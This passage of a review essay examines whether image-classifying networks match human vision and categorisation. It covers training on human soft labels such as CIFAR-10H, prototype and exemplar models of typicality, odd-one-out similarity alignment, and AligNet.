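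Millière and Rathkopf describe a related bias, mechanistic chauvinism, which is the assumption that a machine lacks real competence if it doesn't solve a problem the way people do. A program can be good at addition without adding the way people do, if its method works for new numbers. Similarly, a network that uses unusual cues may still be competent at recognising objects if those cues work on a wide range of new images. The CNNs that learned one kind of noise and then failed on a second don't meet this condition.

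### Why good predictions are not enough

Vision scientists want to know whether a network works like human sight, and its competence alone doesn't show that. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* distinguishes functional models, which reproduce a system's main behaviour, from mechanistic models, which recreate how it works inside. A network can reproduce the main behaviour of human sight well without working the same way inside.

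Bowers and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers had been too quick to treat networks as models of human vision. According to *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, they want researchers to vary one feature of an image at a time and check whether people and networks respond alike. Predicting people's answers to ordinary photographs is a weaker test, because such photographs usually show cues such as outline and fur together.

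A network that passes such a test may still work differently from people. Funke and colleagues give the example of the "rotating snakes", a still picture that appears to move. Other researchers had found that a network reproduced the illusion, but people see the movement only because of small eye movements or blinks, and the network had neither.

A poor match can be misleading too. Firestone points out that a small child would almost certainly score low on behaviour in the Brain-Score ranking, despite having a human brain.

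## Does training on the spread of human judgments make networks more robust?

Training on the spread of human judgments makes networks slightly more accurate on unfamiliar photographs and much less confident when they are wrong. But artificially softened labels, which contain no human judgments, provide much of the same benefit. None of the experiments tested blur, noise or changes of style, so it is unknown whether this training helps with the distortions on which people and networks perform differently.

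### What a single label leaves out

Suppose 60% of people call a small, unclear picture a cat and 40% call it a dog. An ordinary training set records only "cat", while a soft label records both shares. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, proposed training networks on soft labels made from people's answers.

Their argument starts from the purpose of training, which is a low loss (penalty) on images the network hasn't seen yet. The usual loss is $-\log q(c|x)$, where $q(c|x)$ is the probability the network gives to the correct category $c$ of image $x$. If an image like $x$ belongs to category $c$ with probability $p(c|x)$, the expected loss is

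$$-\sum_c p(c|x)\,\log q(c|x)$$

The true probability of each category given an image, $p(c|x)$, is unknown. Training on a single label in effect sets it to 1 for one category and 0 for all the others. Peterson and colleagues instead use $p_{hum}(c|x)$, the share of people who chose each category. The expected loss is then the cross-entropy between the human distribution and the network's, which is lowest when the two are equal.

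The table shows the loss for two predictions about the cat picture, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms).

| Network's prediction | Loss against 60% cat, 40% dog | Loss against "cat" |
|---|---:|---:|
| 95% cat, 5% dog | 1.23 | 0.05 |
| 60% cat, 40% dog | 0.67 | 0.51 |

The cautious prediction has the lower loss when scored against the soft label, but the confident one has the lower loss against the single label. A prediction that matched the soft label perfectly would still have a loss of 0.67, because that much uncertainty is in the votes themselves. The confident prediction's loss is 0.56 higher than this, and the difference is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

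The same difference appears in each training step. The slope of the loss with respect to a category's raw score is $q - p$. If the network assigns "cat" a probability of 95%, its slope is $0.95 - 0.60 = 0.35$ with the soft label, so training lowers the cat score. With the single label, the slope is $0.95 - 1 = -0.05$, so training raises the score, and would still do so at 99%.

The weakest step in the argument is substituting $p_{hum}$ for $p$. People can share a mistaken impression, so if 40% of them see a dog in a picture, that doesn't mean 40% of such pictures show dogs. But Peterson and colleagues only need the human distribution to be closer to $p$ than a single label is.

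### Half a million judgments

Peterson and colleagues built CIFAR-10H to get the human distributions. It covers the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs only 32 pixels wide and high, in ten categories: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. They chose these low-resolution images partly because people rarely disagree about sharp photographs, so measuring that disagreement would take a great many answers.

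Peterson and colleagues recruited 2,571 people online. Each sorted 200 images, 20 per category, by clicking one of ten labels around the picture, with no time limit. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials to check that people were paying attention, and the researchers excluded the 14 people who did badly on these checks. That left 511,400 judgments, or about 51 per image. Most of the disagreement was in about 30% of the images.

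Chang Ortega and colleagues later used CIFAR-10H for their test of uncertainty, and psychologists have fitted models of typicality to it.

### Ibexes as deer, zebras as horses

Peterson and colleagues trained eight CNN designs from scratch, once on the single labels and once on the soft labels. They then tested the networks on image sets increasingly unlike the training images. The most similar set was the other 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10. The least similar, ImageNet-Far, used shrunken ImageNet photographs of related but different things, such as ibexes for "deer" and zebras for "horse".

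| Test images | Accuracy, single labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Loss, single labels | Loss, soft labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Soft labels raised accuracy for every design on every test collection, but only by one or two percentage points. They reduced the loss much more. On ImageNet-Far, the networks trained on single labels got half the answers right, but they were so confident in their wrong answers that their loss was above $\ln 10$, or 2.3, which is the loss of a network that always gives each of the ten categories a probability of 10%. Networks trained on soft labels were far less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right. Their second guess also matched people's second choice about 5% more often.

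Two features of the experiment limit what can be concluded from the accuracy gain. First, the networks learned from only 9,000 images at a time, whereas CIFAR-10 networks normally get 50,000, and the extra information in each label may matter more when there are fewer images. In a further experiment, Peterson and colleagues trained the networks on the usual 50,000 images and then fine-tuned them on soft labels. They report neither a loss nor a gain in accuracy. Second, the answers counted as correct on ImageNet-Far are debatable, since zebras, for example, are counted as horses.

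### Attacks on the networks

The adversarial results follow a similar pattern. Peterson and colleagues attacked the fine-tuned networks with the fast gradient sign method, which calculates whether lightening or darkening each pixel would raise the network's loss, then shifts every pixel in that direction by a small fixed amount. Averaged over the eight networks, accuracy under attack was 21% after fine-tuning on single labels and 25% after fine-tuning on soft labels. Accuracy was higher with soft labels in five networks, lower in two and the same in one. The average loss was 5.7 with single labels and 2.8 with soft labels.

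A stronger attack, which repeats such steps many times, reduced accuracy to 0% for networks trained on single labels and 1% for those trained on soft labels, though the loss rose more slowly with soft labels. Peterson and colleagues say that the soft-label networks take much more effort to attack successfully. But a network that is wrong with 90% confidence can have a much lower loss than one that is wrong with 99.9% confidence. At 1% accuracy, the soft-label networks have no useful defence, so most of the benefit is again lower confidence in wrong answers.

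Human disagreement does help to predict where networks fail. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, scored each CIFAR-10H image by

$$1 - p_{label} + p_{other}$$

where $p_{label}$ is the share of people who chose the recorded label and $p_{other}$ is the share who chose the most popular alternative. An image on which everyone agrees with the label scores 0. The 60/40 picture scores 0.8 if the recorded label is "cat" and 1.2 if it is "dog". The images that leading classifiers got wrong had much higher scores than randomly chosen images, and this was also true of classifiers trained to resist attacks. Some apparent failures of robustness may therefore come from pictures that have no clear answer, and Zhang and Evans suggest letting a system decline to classify them. They didn't train anything on soft labels.

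### Human judgments or just softer labels?

A soft label might help simply because it discourages extreme confidence, regardless of the probabilities it assigns. Peterson and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the same networks on several kinds of label.

One alternative was mixup, which needs no human judgments. It blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion, so a picture made of 70% cat photograph and 30% truck photograph gets the label "70% cat, 30% truck". Another gave every image in a category the same soft label, the average of people's votes for images in that category. These labels show that people often mistake cats for dogs, but not which cats they mistake. A third drew one label at random from the human distribution for an image each time the network trained on it. An image that 60% of people called a cat and 40% called a dog would be labeled "cat" on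 about 60% of passes and "dog" on the rest.

The table gives the loss averaged over the eight networks, calculated from their separate results. A lower loss is better. The new photographs are 2,000 images that other researchers collected to resemble CIFAR-10.

| Labels for fine-tuning | Loss against human votes | Loss against CIFAR-10's labels | Loss on new photographs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single labels | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
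| Mixup | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Human votes, averaged by category | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Human votes for each image | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Labels drawn from the human votes | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

Peterson and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes from imitating human uncertainty, not just from using soft labels. The evidence for this is good when the task is predicting human votes. Labels based on each image's own votes gave the best predictions, and every network trained on them did better than its counterpart trained with mixup.

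The case for training on human judgments is weaker for generalisation. On the new photographs, mixup achieved about 60% of the improvement that the human soft labels did, though it did better than them in two of the eight networks, both ResNets. On held-out CIFAR-10 images with their original labels, mixup did better in all eight. The category averages achieved about 85% of the human soft labels' improvement on the new photographs, so training a network on which particular cats look like dogs seems to add little beyond training it on how much cats look like dogs in general.

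They also considered training on soft labels from other networks, a common technique called knowledge distillation. The combined predictions of all eight networks before fine-tuning had a loss of 0.41 against the human votes, lower than that of a typical single network but higher than that of the networks trained on those votes. They didn't train a network on these predictions, so the comparison doesn't show whether such labels would generalise as well.

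### Asking each person how sure they are

Soft labels made by counting votes can hide people's doubt. If everyone thinks there is a 51% chance that a picture shows a cat and a 49% chance that it shows a dog, everyone clicks "cat" and the soft label is 100% cat. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, therefore asked 248 people for probabilities. Each person named the most likely category and its probability, with the option of adding a second, and ticked any categories that were definitely wrong. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10S, covers 1,000 images, mostly ones that people had disagreed about in CIFAR-10H.

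Labels from about six people per image worked roughly as well for training as votes from 51. But they took longer to collect, about 192 seconds per image instead of 92, because each answer took about 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 for a vote. The method makes more sense when suitable people are hard to find, as in medicine.

Collins and colleagues trained three network designs on about 7,000 images, changed the labels of only 900, and included a control. The table gives results on held-out CIFAR-10H images.

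| Labels for the 900 images | Loss against human votes | Loss after a one-step attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single labels | 2.03 | 15.5 |
| Equal probability for every category | 1.60 | 10.2 |
| CIFAR-10H | 1.33 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-10S | 1.37 | 8.9 |

Labels that give every category the same probability contain no information about the image, but training with them produced about 60% of the reduction in ordinary loss that the CIFAR-10H labels produced, and nearly 80% of the reduction under attack. Most of the reduction in loss under attack therefore doesn't depend on what people saw in the images.

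They also tried label smoothing, which takes a little probability from the correct category and shares it equally among all of them. With one human label drawn at a time, the loss under attack was 8.6 for CIFAR-10H and 8.4 for CIFAR-10S, but label smoothing lowered it to 7.0. On the 100 held-out CIFAR-10S images, which are harder, smoothing did worse than both, at 9.4 against 8.3 and 8.4. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Smoothing also had an advantage because it changed the labels of all the training images, while the human labels covered only 900. That advantage applies in practice too, since smoothing needs no extra human labeling.

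### Retests in 2025 and 2026

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, repeated the basic comparison with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on 8,000 CIFAR-10H images, and averaged the results over ten runs. Calibration error measures how far a network's confidence is from its accuracy. When a well-calibrated network is 80% confident, it is right 80% of the time.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Divergence from human votes | Calibration error |
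|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority vote | 85.7% | 0.57 | 0.070 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 0.47 | 0.060 |
| Human soft labels | 86.9% | 0.36 | 0.019 |
| Mixup | 88.2% | 0.40 | 0.098 |

Mixup gave the highest accuracy and the worst calibration. Training on the human soft labels gave by far the best calibration and raised accuracy by about one percentage point over training on the majority vote, much as in 2019.

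They also gave each image the human votes for some other image, and accuracy fell to 12%. Most images then had the wrong category as well as the wrong spread of votes, so the drop is weak evidence that the spread itself has to match the image. Swapping votes only between images of the same category would test that. The 2019 category averages come closer to such a test, and they worked fairly well.

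When all the votes were used, drawing one label at a time gave the same results as using the full soft label, as expected mathematically on average. With only 5 to 50 votes per image, drawing labels did better in all 12 comparisons, but with five runs each, none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, point out another possible cause of the 2019 gains. Asking 51 people about an image can also correct a wrong label, so a network might improve because "frog" has become "cat" rather than because the new label is soft. To separate the two effects, they had 480 people relabel handwritten digits and computer-generated ambiguous digits, with about six people per image. They then compared networks trained on the original labels,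 the new majority labels and the new soft labels.

For a small CNN tested on handwritten digits that people disagreed about, correcting the labels lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and then softening them raised it by 2.9. On disputed computer-generated digits, each step added 4.4 points. Wrong labels were much more common in that set, where people's majority answer differed from the original label for about a third of the images. Softening also roughly halved the divergence from human answers on disputed digits in both sets. So soft labels have an effect beyond correcting wrong labels. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's retest on CIFAR-10H also supports this, because majority-vote labels make the same corrections but did worse than soft labels.

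The gain in accuracy may disappear when a network already has good representations. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) trained only a small classifier on the output of DINOv2, a transformer that had already learned from a large image collection. It used 1,103 CIFAR-10H images, chosen to include many that people disagreed about. Accuracy was 78.5% with single labels and 78.1% with soft labels, a difference well within chance. Soft labels still reduced divergence from the human votes from 0.60 to 0.41 and made the network's uncertainty follow human disagreement more closely.

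Singh and colleagues argue that where people legitimately disagree, the correct target is the distribution of their answers. This is plausible for one of their other tasks, judging whether a text is polite. It is less plausible for a tiny photograph of a frog, because the animal was a frog however many people took it for a cat. In that case, the votes are useful as a measure of how little people can tell from the picture.

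### Would it help with noise and blur?

ImageNet-Far changes the kind of animal or object shown and the Tübingen distortions don't, so a network that does well on one won't necessarily do well on the other. The 2018 networks that learned to handle one kind of noise but failed on another were trained with correct labels throughout, and it isn't obvious how softer labels would have taught them to ignore speckle.

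Training on the spread of people's votes might make networks more robust to blur. CIFAR-10 images are so small that they have already lost most of their fine detail, so votes on them partly record which categories become confusable when detail is missing. Soft labels might also make a network less confident when it starts labeling every noisy picture a bottle, which would be safer but wouldn't correct the label.

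The soft-label experiments also don't report error consistency, so they can't show whether these networks fail on the same distorted images as people. The 2021 Tübingen data could provide a first test because several people classified each distorted image. Researchers could fine-tune a modern network on people's answers to some distortions and test it on others, with majority labels and mixup as controls. The soft labels would be rough with so few people per image, but Collins et al. and Pavlovic et al. both got useful labels from about six people by letting them express doubt.

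## Do networks find the same category members typical as people do?

Networks trained only to label photographs rank pictures of everyday objects by typicality much as people do. The match is weaker for odd and borderline items, where models fitted to human answers predict people's choices best. Some recent vision-language models judge how similar two pictures are very much as people do. But when language models have to name a member of a category, they give the same answer far more often than people do.

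### How to measure typicality

Researchers usually measure typicality by asking people how good an example of its category an item is. There are also indirect signs. According to *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), people confirm more quickly that a typical item belongs to its category, recall typical members more often, and more readily assume that a new fact about a typical member holds for the whole category. With pictures, researchers can count how many people choose the category's label.

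These measures can rank the same images differently. If people see a sharp photograph of a penguin and a list of ten categories, almost everyone will click "bird", although a penguin is a poor example of one. A tiny, blurred photograph of a robin may get few votes, even though a robin is a good example. The share of votes therefore depends on how clear the picture is and which other categories are on the list. Blur also slows people's responses, which makes response speed a flawed measure of typicality too. When people rate typicality, they may have an ideal in mind instead of the usual case. Most bananas have some spots, but people may rate a spotless yellow one highest.

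### Averages and remembered examples

Psychologists have two classic models of how people judge membership. Both describe each item by a list of numbers, such as its size and colour, so that items are points in a space. Similarity falls off exponentially with the distance $d$ between two points:

$$s(y,z) = e^{-d(y,z)}$$

A prototype model compares a new item $y$ with the average $\mu_C$ of the category's members. An exemplar model compares $y$ with every stored member and adds up the similarities:

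$$S_{prototype}(y,C) = s(y,\mu_C) \qquad S_{exemplar}(y,C) = \sum_{x \in C} s(y,x)$$

In both models, the probability of choosing category $C_i$ is its share of the total:

$$p(C_i|y) = \frac{S(y,C_i)^\gamma}{\sum_j S(y,C_j)^\gamma}$$

A larger $\gamma$ makes the choice more decisive. An item with a high $S$ is also typical, so the models predict typicality as well as choices.

Suppose category A has members at (0,0), (0,2), (2,0) and (6,6), and category B has members at (4,2), (5,2), (7,2) and (8,2). Their averages are (2,2) and (6,2). The member at (6,6) is far from the rest of A, so it is atypical, like a penguin among birds. The table gives each model's answer for two new items, using straight-line distances and $\gamma = 1$.

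| New item | Prototype model | Exemplar model |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | A, 98% | A, 92% |
| (6,5) | B, 88% | A, 73% |

The item at (6,5) is 3 units from B's average and 5 from A's, so the prototype model chooses B. But the item is 1 unit from A's odd member at (6,6), which contributes more similarity than all four members of B together, so the exemplar model chooses A. Both models choose A for the item at (1,1), which lies among A's ordinary members.

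*A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) describes a 1998 experiment in which Smith and Minda used odd category members to compare prototype and exemplar models. Each item had six features, coded 0 or 1. The prototype was 000000 for the first category and 111111 for the second. Most members differed from their prototype in at most one feature, but the first category also contained the exception 111101. A simple prototype model puts this item in the wrong category no matter how long it is trained, while an exemplar model can learn it because it stores the item itself in memory.

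### Bananas and teapots

Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, asked whether CNNs trained on ImageNet labels learn typicality as a by-product. They chose eight categories and found 16 new photographs for each, as varied as possible. Thirty people rated from 1 to 7 how well each picture fitted their idea of the category. Lake and colleagues measured typicality in the networks by the strength of the response to the correct category, assuming that a more typical teapot produces a stronger "teapot" response.

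They compared the two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows four of the eight categories.

| Category | OverFeat | AlexNet | GoogLeNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Banana | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Coffee mug | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Pillow | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Teapot | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Average of all eight | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

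One half of the raters predicted the other half's ratings with a correlation of 0.92, so the networks captured a good part of the human ranking but not all of it. An older kind of classifier, which used hand-designed image features, averaged a correlation of only 0.28 with human ratings. GoogLeNet was the best of the three networks at recognising objects but was no better than the other two at predicting typicality.

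The networks' scores were softmax probabilities, which fall when a picture also resembles another category. The raw scores before softmax gave almost the same averages, between 0.65 and 0.69. Lake and colleagues also built a prototype model inside two of the networks by averaging the representations of 1,300 training photographs per category. In the top layer, this model predicted the ratings as well as the networks' outputs did, but it did worse in earlier layers.

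Some of the differences have plausible explanations. People seemed to compare bananas with an ideal yellow one, while OverFeat rated a spotted banana and a greenish plantain about as highly as a yellow banana. It also rated decorative cushions above bed pillows, perhaps because ImageNet's training photographs include few bed pillows. With only 16 pictures per category, the correlation for each category is imprecise, though all three networks did badly on teapots. The wide choice of pictures probably helped the networks, since very different items are easier to rank than similar ones.

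### Which model fits people's choices?

Laboratory experiments had mostly favoured exemplar models over prototype models, but they used simple artificial shapes with a few obvious features. *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) tested both models on photographs. It used the half-million CIFAR-10H judgments, which record how people's choices were spread over ten categories, not how typical they found each image.

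The models needed numbers to describe each photograph, and Battleday and colleagues tried five sources: the raw pixels, a hand-designed summary of edge directions, an image generator trained without labels, and two CNNs trained on CIFAR-10 labels, AlexNet and the newer DenseNet. They then fitted the models to some of the human choices and tested them on others. Fitting changed how much each feature $k$ counted towards the distance:

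$$d(y,z) = \sum_k \frac{(y_k - z_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2}$$

A small $\sigma_k$ makes differences in that feature matter more. The simplest prototype model gave all features the same weight. A second fitted one set of weights shared by all categories, and the most flexible fitted a separate set for each category.

The choice of representation mattered much more than the choice between prototype and exemplar models. Both kinds of model predicted people well with the two CNNs' representations and poorly with the other three. Battleday and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the work, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks* (2019), that the CNNs' representations roughly halved the models' loss. These CNNs had an advantage because they had learned from labels for the same ten categories people chose between.

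The prototype models with fitted weights did about as well as the exemplar models. The 2019 version claimed that prototypes outperformed exemplars, but the published paper calls them comparable. Even comparable performance is surprising, because a prototype model makes only one comparison per category, while the exemplar model made 1,000.

Prototype and exemplar models may have done about equally well partly because the images were represented with many features. Battleday and colleagues simulated artificial categories and found that exemplar models did better when complicated categories had few features and many training examples. This advantage disappeared with many features, because a simple boundary can then separate even complicated categories. Another possible reason is that CNNs learn representations in which simple boundaries separate the categories, which suits prototype models.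 That can't be the whole explanation, since the two kinds of model also did about equally well with raw pixels. The two theories are therefore hard to distinguish using these photographs and representations, and the result doesn't show that people store averages.

### The odd one out

Both models depend on similarity, which researchers can also test directly. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2017) found that networks trained to classify objects predicted people's similarity judgments surprisingly well but missed some of their structure.

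Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, made a much larger comparison. They used 1.46 million answers to an odd-one-out task covering 1,854 kinds of object. In this task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others. A candelabra is the obvious choice when shown with a cat and a dog, but people disagree when it is shown with a knife and a table.

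To get a network's answer, Muttenthaler and colleagues calculated how similar its representations of the three pictures were, pair by pair, and chose the picture outside the most similar pair. If the similarities were 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.2 for cat and candelabra and 0.1 for dog and candelabra, the candelabra would be the odd one out. Random guessing would match people's answers a third of the time. Because people disagree with each other, even a perfect model could match only about 67% of their answers.

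Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a network's accuracy on ImageNet barely predicted how well it matched people, with a correlation of 0.10. Networks with different designs but the same training objective matched people about equally well, even though their ImageNet accuracies differed. Among ResNet-50 networks, changing the objective made a substantial difference. The number of parameters was unrelated to how well a network matched people. These results are more reliable than a ranking of unrelated models because the networks in each comparison differed mainly in one respect.

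A network might contain the features that people use but weight them differently. To test this, Muttenthaler and colleagues used some of the human answers to learn a linear transformation, which rescales and mixes a network's existing features. The transformation substantially improved the match with human answers for objects that had not been used to fit it. It also improved the match with two other sets of similarity judgments, which people had made by arranging pictures on a screen. Much of the structure in human similarity judgments was therefore already in the networks' representations.

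Training data clearly affected scores in this test. The best models were those trained on images with text and a very large vision transformer trained on about 3 billion images. They all scored between 60% and 61.5%, about 80% of the way from guessing to the best possible score. The image-text models scored much the same although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that more images would close the gap. A model built only from people's answers, without the pictures, reached 64%. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) uses 4.7 million such answers to retrain networks, rather than only fitting a transformation.

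The match also depended on what the pictures had in common. Networks represented food and animals well, but networks trained on ImageNet did badly when the two similar objects were related to sport or royalty. People may group a ball and a racket by their use, which a label such as "racket" doesn't specify.

### Rocks and colours

Vision-language models can answer questions about similarity directly. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, had several models rate how alike the rocks looked in all 64,620 pairs of 360 photographs, on a scale from 1 to 9. They used the ratings to place the rocks in an eight-dimensional space where similar rocks lie close together. With GPT-4o's ratings, the positions matched human measurements closely for lightness (a correlation of 0.93) and shininess (0.91), but poorly for the balance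 of red and green (0.32).

Sanders and colleagues then put these positions into an exemplar model to predict how people who had learned ten categories of rock would classify 120 rocks. The predictions were better with ratings from GPT-4o or Llama 4 than with ratings from people. But most pairs had only one or two human ratings, so the human positions were noisy. A model that rates every pair fairly consistently can avoid much of that noise, so the better predictions don't mean that the models capture human perception better than people do.

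Colour names allow a more direct comparison of typical and less typical cases. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) showed six fairly small models the 330 colour samples from a classic study of colour naming. The models' names matched people's 83% to 100% of the time on 111 strong, typical colours. On the full set, the models were compared with two programs that imitate human colour naming, and matched them only 64% to 83% of the time.

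The full set includes the 111 typical colours, so the match on the others was probably lower still. The model GLM4.1V matched people on every typical colour. If the two programs also agree with people on those colours, GLM4.1V matched the programs on only about two-thirds of the rest. But people also agree less with each other about intermediate colours, so comparing two people would show some of the same drop.

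### Typical birds and typical trees in language

The evidence from words is less favourable. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested more than 40 language models on 1,049 items from the classic experiments of the 1970s. When they grouped the models' representations of the items' names by similarity, the groups matched human categories much better than chance. They then checked whether the names of more typical members were closer to the category's name, for example whether "robin" was closer to "bird" than "penguin" was. The rank correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models, but 0.38 for BERT, an older and much smaller model.

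These correlations are far below the 0.67 for photographs, but the tests differ. The CNNs had learned to give images of each category a high score for that category, while the language models had not been trained to place "robin" near "bird". Measuring only closeness may also miss knowledge that a model would use in an answer, much as it missed some of the information in the vision networks until Muttenthaler and colleagues transformed their features.

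*The One-Word Census* (2026) surveyed 105 language models, asking each to name one member of a category, such as a fruit or a tree. On 14 categories with full human data, the most popular answer made up 75% of the models' answers, while people's most popular answer made up 34% of theirs. For trees, 95% of the models' answers were "oak", compared with 31% of people's first answers. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people but accounted for only 3 of 828 model answers.

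The models chose plausible members, since 92% of their votes went to something that at least one person had also named. But their top answer matched people's in only 5 of the 14 categories. Counting only each model's most frequent answer hides some of the variety in its answers. People also listed as many members as they could, while the models had to give just one.

### Odd and borderline members

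Agreement between a network and people about typical members is weak evidence of how the network will classify unusual ones. In the example with categories A and B, the prototype and exemplar models put the item at (1,1) in the same category but the item at (6,5) in different ones. Two systems can have different category boundaries and still classify everything near the middle of a category the same way. In Lake and colleagues' experiment, some of the largest differences between the network and people were for pictures that the network assigned to another category, such as a red bathtub that it labelled a dining table.

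In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) used borderline pictures to compare eight CNNs, trained with one label per image, with the human votes in CIFAR-10H. On 50.4% of the images, all eight networks gave the same answer while people were divided. This figure exaggerates the difference, because people counted as divided if just one vote out of about 51 differed. If people accidentally clicked the wrong label just 1% of the time, about 40% of perfectly clear images would get at least one stray vote.

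A better measure is the rank correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's disagreement, which was only 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H. It was 0.41 to 0.55 on photographs of facial expressions, where people disagreed more often and the networks had learned from majority votes. This weakness doesn't show up in accuracy, since most of the networks were wrong on just eight of the 5,044 CIFAR-10H images on which people were divided but the networks were not.

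A network's representation can still contain more information about borderline cases than its answers show. Battleday and colleagues fitted prototype and exemplar models to DenseNet's representations, and the best model predicted people's choices better than DenseNet's own probabilities did, mainly because it did better on images that people found ambiguous. The best prototype model also predicted people's second most common choice 3% more often. But Battleday and colleagues had thousands of human answers for the same ten categories, so this doesn't show that the fitted weights would work for unusual members of a new category.

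## Does matching human similarity and typicality make networks generalise as people do?

Networks trained to match human similarity judgments become somewhat more accurate on unfamiliar images. For learning from few examples, however, most of the gain also appears when the same training uses no human judgments. The main studies didn't test whether these networks misclassify the same images as people. These studies also trained networks on similarity or on the image regions people use, but never on typicality ratings, so any separate effect of typicality remains untested.

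### Better or more human-like

A network can generalise better without generalising more like people. Suppose people correctly name 70 of 100 unfamiliar pictures. Network A correctly names 90, but its ten errors are all on pictures that people find easy. Network B correctly names the same 70 as people and gives the same wrong answers as they do to the other 30. Network A generalises better than network B but less like people.

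Real networks also show this split between accuracy and human-like generalisation. The most accurate models on LAION-C beat people on average, probably in part because they use cues that people don't. Wolff and colleagues made CLIP's errors more human-like by blurring its test images, but its accuracy fell. Engineers usually want higher accuracy, but a network needs to generalise as people do if we want to predict how it will classify an odd new case from how people would classify it.

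### Learning from an imitation of human choices

The main experiment on similarity is *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, led by Lukas Muttenthaler. When it appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said that bringing vision models closer to human knowledge makes them more robust and better at generalising.

The researchers had 4.7 million human answers to the odd-one-out task, but these covered only 1,854 pictures. They therefore built a teacher, a network that imitates the human answers and can judge any picture. Their method, AligNet, works as follows:

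1. Take SigLIP, a large model trained on images and text, and fit a linear transformation of its representations to the human answers. This raised its agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%, where the best possible score is about 67%.
2. Use the transformed representations to sort the ImageNet photographs into clusters, and draw ten million sets of three, with two pictures from one cluster and one from another.
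3. Have the teacher judge how likely each pair in a set is to be the most similar pair.
4. Fine-tune other networks (the students) to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original settings.

Softmax turns the teacher's three similarities into probabilities. For example, similarities of 2 for a lizard and a dog, 1 for the lizard and a fern, and 0 for the dog and the fern become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The student learns that the fern is probably the odd one out and that the lizard looks a little like it. This kind of correction was needed because a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels had placed lizards near some plants and fruits that shared their colour, texture or background.

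To test the students, the AligNet team collected new odd-one-out answers from 473 people, with five people judging each set of three pictures. When the pictures showed quite different things, the vision transformer's agreement with the majority answer rose from 36.1% to 67.7%. A single person agreed with the majority of the others 61.9% of the time. The student could score higher because a majority answer leaves out much of the variation between individuals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a multimodal model from 2025, scored 61.3% without this training. The students also became less certain about the sets that people took longer to judge.

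The students' accuracy on unfamiliar images improved less. In one-shot learning, a simple classifier learns from one labelled picture per category and then has to classify other pictures. The students did better than the original networks in 32 of 40 comparisons. They also did better on the BREEDS test, where a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles as dogs. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

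The gains were small on the kinds of image most often used to compare people and networks. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points on average on the corrupted pictures of ImageNet-C, and by 1.4 points on a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The SigLIP students got slightly worse on both. The researchers didn't expect much improvement here, since better information about how lizards relate to dogs doesn't help a network recognise noisy images. SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger model, gained almost no accuracy or lost some on the tests with altered ImageNet pictures.

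### What the human answers add

These gains could come from the human answers or from learning from a large, capable teacher. The AligNet study separated these explanations by repeating the training with a teacher that had never been fitted to human answers. This is a good control because these students received just as much information about each set of pictures.

Most of the improvement in one-shot learning remained. Students of the human-fitted teacher did better in 80 of 110 comparisons, so the human answers helped, but the difference was much smaller than the gain over the original networks. Similarly, artificially softened labels brought much of the benefit of human votes.

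One-shot accuracy was consistently and substantially lower when the sets of three pictures were completely random than when they were based on the teacher's clusters. Drawing two pictures from one ImageNet category and one from another worked as well as using the clusters. Fine-tuning two networks directly on the human answers, without a teacher, nearly always lowered their one-shot accuracy, probably because they learned too much about those 1,854 pictures.

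The team reports the control for one-shot learning but not for BREEDS or ImageNet-A, so it is uncertain how much the human answers contributed to robustness.

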